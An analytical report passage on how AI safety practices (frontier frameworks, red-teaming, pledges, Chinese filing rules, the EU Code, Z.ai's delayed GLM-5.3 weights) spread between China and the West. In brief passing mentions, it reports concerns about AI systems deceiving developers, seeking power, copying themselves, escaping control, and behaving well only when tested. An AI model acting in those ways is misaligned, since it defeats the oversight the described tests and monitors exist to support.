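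Some joint work combines research with diplomacy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and several Western policy institutes. The writers work together much as they would on any paper, but the report reviews scientific evidence for governments, so its influence would count partly as an effect of official cooperation.

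Political pressure is making ordinary co-authorship riskier. The Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, has criticised MIT, Stanford and other universities for publishing dozens of papers with SAIRI, a Chinese AI institute. It links the institute to CETC, a state-owned company that the US Treasury has sanctioned over its role in surveillance. It also found papers from the institute that acknowledged American government funding, including 13 that named the National Science Foundation. The foundation objects to surveillance and military technology, but a cautious university may respond by discouraging all joint work with Chinese partners, including work on safety. Chinese researchers could still read and cite American safety papers, but they would have fewer chances to learn the harder methods from the people who developed them.

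## What diplomacy and expert meetings have changed

Even if political pressure makes joint research harder, governments can still help safety practices spread between China and the West. They have tried since 2023, first through international summits and then through direct talks between the United States and China. Of these meetings, only the 2024 Seoul summit gave AI developers a specific task with a deadline.

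### The official record

| Meeting | What the Chinese side did | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Nothing binding, though governments encouraged them to test their models |
| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Met American officials | Nothing |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | One company signed a pledge | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
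| Paris summit, February 2025 | Signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused | Nothing specific |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to start an AI dialogue | Nothing |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, September 2026 | Agreed to a channel for reporting serious AI incidents | Nothing |
| Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Discussed human control of AI | Nothing specific |

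The most practical result of the Bletchley summit was a separate agreement on testing, which China didn't join. Out-Law News reports that governments agreed to build their own testing capacity, and that Britain would set up its AI Safety Institute to test models with participating developers. China also didn't join the ministers' statement at Seoul, in which 27 other countries and the European Union said they would work on shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

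According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to the Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, and the talks made no meaningful progress. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) is slightly more positive, crediting the talks with an agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement required nothing of AI companies. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

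In May 2026, China announced a new dialogue with the United States but didn't describe an agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to groups other than governments. In September, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

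On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest the two governments have come to discussing a specific safety practice. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said they had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that Bessent also described an agreement to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it.

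### The Seoul pledge as an experiment

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring a risk below that level. The companies were to define these thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025.

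Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic, according to MLex (2025). The Paris summit opened three days later, so the newcomers had almost no time to meet the original deadline.

The table combines METR's lists of signatories and published frameworks as of December 2025. Its last row shows the other seven of the nine leading Chinese companies.

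| Group | Companies | Full framework | Partial framework | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signatories | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatories from other countries except China | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese signatories | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leading Chinese companies that didn't sign | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The two partial cases are IBM, which summarised its existing rules, and Samsung, whose framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

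Signing the pledge made no visible difference in China. Z.ai signed but still had no safety framework sixteen months after the deadline. It scored 0.88 out of 4.3 in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while Alibaba, which hadn't signed, scored 0.87. Both received a D- for safety frameworks and an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek didn't sign either but now has a risk policy, so a Chinese company can evidently adopt one without signing.

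Some Western signatories failed too. France's Mistral published no framework and scored 0.33, below every Chinese company in the index. Even so, the Chinese failures are unlikely to be pure chance. Eight of the twenty signatories had no full framework. If nationality made no difference, the probability that all three Chinese companies would be among those eight is:

(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) ≈ 0.05

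This suggests that the pledge worked less well in China than elsewhere, but not that it had no effect there. If signing had given each of the three Chinese companies an even chance of publishing a framework, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that none of them did.

The evidence that the pledge worked is better outside China. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, close to the deadline. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts this kind of burst when companies respond to outside pressure. The pledge can't explain the first frameworks, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit.

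G42 and South Korea's Naver also show that a practice can reach companies outside the West after a government pledge. But Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 a month before the Seoul summit, so it is unclear whether the pledge or the American partnership influenced G42 more.

Companies chose whether to sign the pledge, which weakens all these comparisons. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute found that no leader of the other eight companies had signed it. Z.ai might therefore take more care than its Chinese rivals even without the pledge. If it had published a framework on time, its leaders' existing concerns would explain this just as well as the summit would.

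Z.ai signed the pledge voluntarily but did not publish a framework. That makes the pledge look less effective, because a company with worried leaders should have been among the most likely in China to keep its promise. But other events may have interfered. The United States put the company, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, a month before the deadline, which gave it less reason to please Western governments. Around the same time, 01.AI stopped training its largest models, so it had less need for a framework.

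The companies that didn't sign the Seoul commitments are also an imperfect comparison group, because the commitments may have influenced them indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that a Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 used language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. If Chinese companies borrowed from Seoul through that pledge, comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss part of the summit's effect.

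A company without a framework may still have safety practices. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its ability to replace a model worldwide with an earlier version within twelve hours, and had held a full emergency drill in the past year. These are the company's own statements, and such a replacement wouldn't affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded. Z.ai also said that it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control, but hadn't published it because the field was changing quickly and the solutions were uncertain.

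Some companies published frameworks without the hardest promise, which is to halt release or development under stated conditions. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. The pledge may have persuaded several companies to publish a framework, but it hasn't held them to a commitment to pause.

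### What followed from expert meetings

Experts from China and the West have continued to meet during gaps in official contact. The most technical series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading computer scientists from both sides five times since October 2023, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their developers.

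A Chinese practice may have followed from that meeting. In July 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed "yellow lines" as warnings and red lines as limits. A year later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the laboratory and Concordia published a risk framework based on this idea. Most of its seven risks closely match one of the five red lines, and only the red line on seeking power has no close match. The laboratory also put the framework into practice by testing models against its limits.

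The scientists' list probably wasn't the only source. The framework also covers persuasion, which the Beijing list lacks but OpenAI's framework had included until a few months earlier. Concordia itself says the framework resembles frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. The laboratory could have taken the framework's structure from company documents without anyone attending a meeting. The dialogue may have mattered more by giving senior Chinese scientists a public statement they had helped write.

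The series has had less visible influence on companies. Participants at its Shanghai meeting in July 2025 signed a statement warning that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control, and calling on developers to give assurances that their models were safe. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, was among the signatories, but five months later StepFun still had no published framework.

Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which has a broader audience of officials, companies and researchers, devoted one of its main sessions to safety for the first time in 2025. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speech may have shown what worried Yu, but it didn't change CAICT's published work, since the institute's safety report four months later didn't cover such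 weapons.

Conference organisers also released an action plan calling for shared platforms where countries would recognise one another's safety tests. Concordia found no government body responsible for carrying it out. The number of sessions on safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

The conference has been more useful as an occasion for releasing work. The Shanghai framework came out there in 2025, and version 2.0 of Concordia's monitoring platform followed in 2026. Both groups would probably have published without it. Concordia also runs a safety forum at the conference, where speakers discussed open-weight models in 2026, according to Concordia AI. The forum may have contributed to the guidance that Concordia and Z.ai published in November, but Concordia had been working on the subject anyway.

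The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has reached Chinese policy debates. Xiao (2026) used it in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* to argue that the United States and China should prioritize AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank, also cited it shortly before Trump's visit in May 2026. No developer in either country is known to have changed its testing because of the report.

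In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The visit was unusual because knowledge passed from China to America. The Americans were particularly interested in whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, adds that Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. The visit has led to no known change in practice, although only a few weeks have passed.

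### Did research cooperation outlast politics?

The essay in China Focus, a blog at the University of California San Diego, argues that cooperation between researchers grew while cooperation on policy collapsed. It gives the example of the 2025 Paris summit, when Chinese institutions launched a new network for AI safety research in the same week that the United States refused to sign the summit declaration. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had kept up a privately funded dialogue since 2019, with twelve rounds of talks. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms for national security, and they updated it in January 2026.

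The essay compares this record with climate cooperation, which depended on political leaders and shrank when the United States lost interest. It gives three reasons why cooperation on AI research proved more durable: the risks threaten both countries, no international scientific body assesses them as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and the experts know one another from earlier jobs and projects.

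The record of meetings supports the claim that contact survived, but the evidence that it grew is thinner because the essay doesn't count joint projects over time. Zhang and colleagues found that the wider network of AI research collaboration had been splitting since 2022, so any growth must be confined to a small community of safety and governance experts. By the essay's own account, the results rarely reach American policymakers. For example, the US standards institute NIST has no procedure for using the definitions in the glossary.

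The political half of the argument was soon out of date. The essay cites events up to March 2026 and suggests that an official framework for US–China cooperation on AI might not emerge under Trump. In May the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue, and in September they added the incident channel. Official cooperation had recovered, but the agreements had little technical content.

The experts may have helped bring about that recovery. Just before the May meeting, Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua, proposed technical exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made similar suggestions. By November the two governments had agreed to an incident channel, and Bessent was talking about exchanging testing methods. This fits Haas's account, in which experts supply ideas when officials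 face an unfamiliar problem.

Other explanations are also plausible. Officials didn't need AI researchers to suggest a hotline, since nuclear powers have used them for decades. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model also found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, which alarmed leaders around the world, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Chinese think tank that cited Bengio's report also mentioned Mythos. Expert contact may have shaped the agenda, but alarm about Mythos probably did more to get the presidents to discuss it.

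### Whether official talks make room for technical ones

Supporters of diplomacy can reply that it can help practices spread indirectly. Official approval can make it safer for researchers and company staff to meet, and can determine which risks they discuss. This matters more in China, where leading safety institutions are closer to the state. China's association of AI safety institutions debuted at the Paris summit, and an economic planning official said in July 2025 that its founders had government support. The association then organised the main safety session at the Shanghai conference. So although the Paris summit produced no new duties for developers, China used it to present a body that could work with them.

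Xiao similarly argued in September 2026 that regular official talks could build technical confidence between the two countries. If the countries do share testing methods, company engineers may find it easier to compare results openly. Government approval could especially help with complex tests, which people learn by working together, according to Ding's account of nuclear safety.

However, earlier exchanges suggest that official talks aren't a requirement. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models with American and British tools in 2025, and DeepSeek published its scores on six foreign benchmarks that September. Both needed only public tests and papers, and both did this during the two years when Washington and Beijing weren't formally discussing AI risks. Official talks could still help with work that needs more than public material, but there is no example yet of the 2026 dialogue doing so.

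Talks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to a lack of agencies that can evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow up on decisions. It warns that approval from two presidents creates "a channel rather than a process" without such agencies.

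Governments can also use safety as a reason to restrict contact. Cai warned that concern about AI security shouldn't justify limits on open-source models, scientific exchange or researchers' movement. She also said that China wouldn't accept a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. If a dialogue led to tighter controls on open-weight models, it might reduce some risks but close the developer channels through which most shared testing has spread.

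### What rivals can safely share

Whether a technical exchange is wise depends on its subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers three main dangers: joint work could advance harmful capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do damage. The paper concludes that two areas look suitable for cooperation: shared protocols and ways of verifying that others are keeping an agreement.

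An agreed protocol for a hacking test might specify which tools a model gets, how many attempts it has, and how testers report the result. That would make separately run Cybench scores easier to compare without anyone handing over a model. Officials could start with this kind of exchange if they act on Bessent's proposal.

Exchanging the full contents of a biological weapons test would be riskier, because an attacker could learn from the questions and expert notes which steps are hardest and how to get a model to help with them. The tests that spread least easily through public channels are also among the most dangerous to share privately. Governments might agree on how to describe the results while keeping the questions secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the testers.

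Verification could include checking whether a data centre is training a model larger than an agreement allows. Developers have little commercial reason to build such checks for their rivals, so the checks are unlikely to spread the way model cards did. But they would matter a great deal for any pause in development. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing. The Future of Life Institute notes that they would do so only if several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. Companies couldn't tell from a rival's system card whether the rival had stopped training. Inspectors would need access to the rival's computers, and the US and Chinese governments would have to agree to let them in.

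## What law and regulators have changed

Governments can require safety practices at home without an international agreement. If law were the main reason developers adopt these practices, most would appear around legal deadlines and few where no rule applies. Chinese tests for politically sensitive content fit this pattern. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon mostly don't, because developers and laboratories in both China and the West began them before any law required them.

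### What Chinese companies must do before launch

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. A company must assess the safety of its service and file it with the internet regulator before launch, as CAICT explains in a January 2026 report on AI safety governance. Concordia AI likens the process to licensing and says it tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Companies registered 238 services in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

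The law is clearly the cause here, and no Western example was needed. Outsiders see so little of the testing partly because the rule has companies submit their assessments to the regulator but doesn't require them to publish the results.

In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. The filing system now covers models that run on a user's phone as well as online services.

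Open-weight models are harder to fit into this system. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's regulation of services hosted there as unusually well developed, especially on political content. The government could also stop companies from publishing weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster infers that officials didn't consider the risks of these models unacceptable.

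Some Chinese legal scholars want stricter rules for the most capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University to require only a filing for ordinary open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and those most important to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Neither proposal had become law by August 2026. Huang's rule would give Chinese companies a legal reason, which they now lack, to test for weapons risks.

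Rules on AI companions show how laws can produce similar safety practices in two countries without any contact between developers. Since 15 July 2026, Chinese providers have had to intervene when a user appears to be at risk of suicide, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A California law passed in autumn 2025 also requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Chinese officials may have known about the California law, since CAICT mentions it. But CAICT also discusses a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after using ChatGPT, and such cases could have prompted both governments to act.

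Companies can influence these rules. The Chinese draft required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, but the final version replaced this with a looser duty to help. Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale.

### A voluntary pledge with a ministry behind it

The pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 is somewhere between self-regulation and law. CAICT drafted and published it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. Of the nine leading Chinese developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun signed. The other signatories included Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime and two state telecoms companies.

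The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. Each company would appoint someone to lead its safety work, red-team its models before releasing or updating them, and protect its data and infrastructure. It would also tell the public about its models' limits and risks, and study the dangers of newer systems such as AI agents. Each company would set its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions when releasing open models.

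In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds passages in the Chinese text that are identical to the Seoul commitments and concludes that Seoul probably inspired the text directly. However, the Chinese version left out Seoul's central demand, to set limits on dangerous capabilities and stop if a model exceeded them. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered such limits too restrictive while it was trying to encourage the industry.

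The pledge required little of DeepSeek in practice. The company had promised to inform the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others", but about a month later it released R1 with a model card that contained no safety results. DeepSeek could still argue that it had complied, because the pledge included the words "or others".

CAICT followed up in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, including how they organised their safety teams and carried out red-teaming. One practice from each company for each of the six promises would have made 108, so the disclosures covered at most 40% of that number. CAICT describes the 43 as typical examples, so the companies may do more. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, but CAICT still described verifying the disclosures as future work.

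In July 2025, CAICT and other members of China's association of AI safety institutions issued an expanded text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. It added a promise of international cooperation and called for more work on the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) say in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader replied below the article that the new text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign. The text supports the reader's point, because it names the association's members as its authors and lists no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

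A Chinese company may start red-teaming under the 2024 pledge because it expects a law to require it later, even if no current law mentions the practice. Singer notes that the same alliance issued recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which later became a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### How foreign ideas enter Chinese guidance

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's broadest official statement on AI risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has updated it every September since 2024. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, describes the first version as non-binding. The framework therefore influences companies mainly by showing what regulators care about and what later standards may require.

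| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | First national list of AI risks and responses |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | More detailed risk categories and grades of severity |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Closer match between risk level and safeguards, from data to supply chain |

The second version brought the framework closer to Western concerns. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (SESEC, 2025) describes the framework's new system for grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. TC260 published this version the same month DeepSeek added safety results to its R1 paper. DeepSeek had already submitted the paper for review, so the framework is unlikely to have prompted the tests.

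TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write it under the internet regulator's guidance. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such checks could make it harder to adopt a practice only on paper. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, told CNR that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

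Chinese guidance also takes ideas from Western companies. CAICT's January 2026 report recommends that developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. It describes a test by Anthropic and its partners that confuses a model about whether it is in training or in use, so that it can't behave well only when tested. It also discusses OpenAI's work on monitoring a model's reasoning. CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help with the report, so these leading companies had a direct connection to the body recommending the methods.

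CAICT cites the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, but lists the four risks from the first, including persuasion, which OpenAI had removed. This mistake could help researchers trace CAICT's influence. If a Chinese company's policy repeated it, the company probably learned about OpenAI's framework from CAICT or another Chinese summary. The policy would then be partly the result of a Western developer's document and partly of a Chinese state institute's work, so it is misleading to count law and developer channels as entirely separate.

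Foreign companies take part in writing Chinese standards too. TC260's working group on AI security has 89 members, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Concordia AI has also joined. The group is working on two mandatory standards, so a testing method that one of these members proposes could eventually become compulsory for every company in China.

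### Ethics committees

China's rules on science ethics apply earlier in a model's development than the filing system does. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they proceed. An earlier draft required institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception, according to Concordia AI.

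Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An institution can pay a service centre to do either review, but the same centre can't do both for one project. CAICT, which already writes standards, tests models and organises industry pledges, has said it may set up such a centre.

China's general science ethics rules of 2023 require organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to have an ethics committee of at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. Concordia AI's account of the 2026 measures doesn't mention a minimum size. A company with a seven-member committee may therefore be following the 2023 rules, and the number alone wouldn't show that it had copied a foreign laboratory. DeepSeek may likewise have drawn on Chinese rules or standards wherever the wording of its risk policy resembles them.

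It is too early to tell whether the committees will make models safer, because the 2026 measures leave the details of risk assessment and reviewers' qualifications to later standards. A committee could examine whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, or could only approve a form about privacy and bias.

### What Europe and the United States require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how a company can comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

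- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model, and add safeguards if the risk is too high. It describes its general approach in a framework and the results for each model in a report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) compares these two documents with the safety policies and model cards that companies already had. European officials therefore turned existing company practice into a way of complying with the law. They also asked for more than companies were already doing, since no company's policy fully covered all four risks when the Code appeared.

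The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers didn't sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies that sign get an easier way to show compliance with the AI Act, while the rest have to show it by other means. A Chinese company that sells a model in the EU is therefore bound by the Act even if it hasn't signed the Code.

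Many Chinese releases may still escape the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, and the extra training for R1 probably added little. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, by a separate decision.

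Free, open-source models below the threshold are also exempt from the Code's documentation requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of these duties applied, and developers have until August 2027 to bring such older models into compliance. So European law can't explain why DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in September 2025. It could have more influence on newer, larger Chinese models, especially because the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

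The Code also makes some safety work hard for outsiders to see. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks. AI Frontiers says that companies must also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but CSET points out that this requirement applies only under limited conditions. Mistral, which signed the Code but had no public framework in mid-2026, may have given regulators one that the public cannot read.

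American states emphasise publication more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027.

When lawmakers draw on company policies and improve them, companies can adopt the improved version. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a model policy based mainly on the EU Code, but also on existing company policies and SB 53. A Chinese developer with no legal duties in California or Europe could adapt it. The resulting policy would resemble Anthropic's partly because Anthropic's practice had influenced the law.

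### What developers say about their motives

Chinese developers' own accounts suggest that law matters a great deal to them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In it, Graylin reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. They follow government rules, which they already find burdensome, and pay little attention to loss of control.

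These are one visitor's impressions of conversations with unnamed people, and Graylin doesn't say how many laboratories they represented. Still, companies have little reason to invent such an unflattering account, and it fits the other evidence. Chinese companies routinely filter political content, as the law requires, but rarely publish tests of whether their models will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

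Some of Graylin's contacts also argued that American limits on chip exports make Chinese models less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to skimp on testing. This claim deserves more suspicion, since Chinese companies want the restrictions lifted for commercial reasons. It is plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as retraining a model to see how dangerous it could become. But a chip shortage can't explain why a company with enough computing power to train R1 published no results from a simple set of harmful prompts.

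Triolo, writing in the same publication, is more optimistic and sees a growing network of Chinese institutions that can test advanced models. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin describes companies. Triolo adds that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has the authority to demand access to a company's model before release. A Chinese institute can therefore develop a good test that companies don't have to run on their models.

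In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders offered a different defence, saying that companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. That objection is fair for tests that ignore Chinese law or measure only the dangers that worry Western researchers, but it doesn't explain the unfiltered R1's weak results on DeepSeek's own test.

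Commercial motives are often easier to confirm. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company turned to open release after seeing the attention DeepSeek's R1 received. Li added that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's closed online service. A developer in this position might publish safety results to win foreign customers' trust, even if no regulator asked for them.

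### Which practices came before the law

The table compares when several practices appeared with the legal requirements at the time.

| Practice | When it appeared | Did a law require it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Proposed in 2018 | No |
| Red-teaming of leading American models | By early 2023 | No |
| Frontier safety frameworks | 2023 | No |
| Filing of Chinese chatbots before launch | 2023 | Yes |
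| Shanghai AI Laboratory's broad tests for dangerous capabilities | July 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek's published safety scores for R1 | September 2025 | No |
| Intervention for users of Chinese AI companions at risk of suicide | Required since July 2026 | Yes, though some companies may have started earlier |
| Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | No |

Most of the practices that Chinese and Western developers now share therefore can't have originated in law. Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest example. When companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish these frameworks, several already had one, and the UK government described the commitment as voluntary. Meta has also published a framework, although it refused to sign the EU Code.

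A government can put pressure on companies without passing a law. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but the practice became a common promise after the American government asked for it. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to test for risks such as their models helping people with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

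Z.ai may have been under similar pressure. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 the following month. The timing makes official influence possible, but the company also had its own reason for caution, because it had trained the model to find security flaws.

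Law may do more to keep a practice going than to start it. When competition increased, several Western companies weakened their voluntary promises to pause development. A signatory to the EU Code must keep its framework up to date and tell the AI Office about changes, so it can't drop a safeguard quietly. But it still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, and under pressure it could raise that limit and continue development.

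## Two recent Chinese decisions traced to their sources

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks, citing safety. On 3 December DeepSeek published the conditions its future models must meet before it releases their weights. American companies had taken similar steps earlier, and both decisions are documented well enough to check whether the Chinese companies were following their example.

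### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai wrote in its launch post that GLM-5.3's hacking skills created "clear dual-use risks" and that selected security partners would test the model first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reposted by ChinaTechNews. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

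In spring 2026 Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair security flaws, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's announcement echoed Glasswing's language when it promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". Only these journalists, not Z.ai, are known to have linked the two releases, and two companies could easily write such a phrase independently.

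"Trusted access" is more distinctive, but it points to OpenAI rather than Anthropic. OpenAI had run a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber since February 2026, which gave verified security professionals more help with hacking tasks. OpenAI also provides the closest precedent for delaying open weights. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that weights could not be taken back once released. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. Anthropic never released the weights of Mythos, so Z.ai could not have learned from it how to stage an open release.

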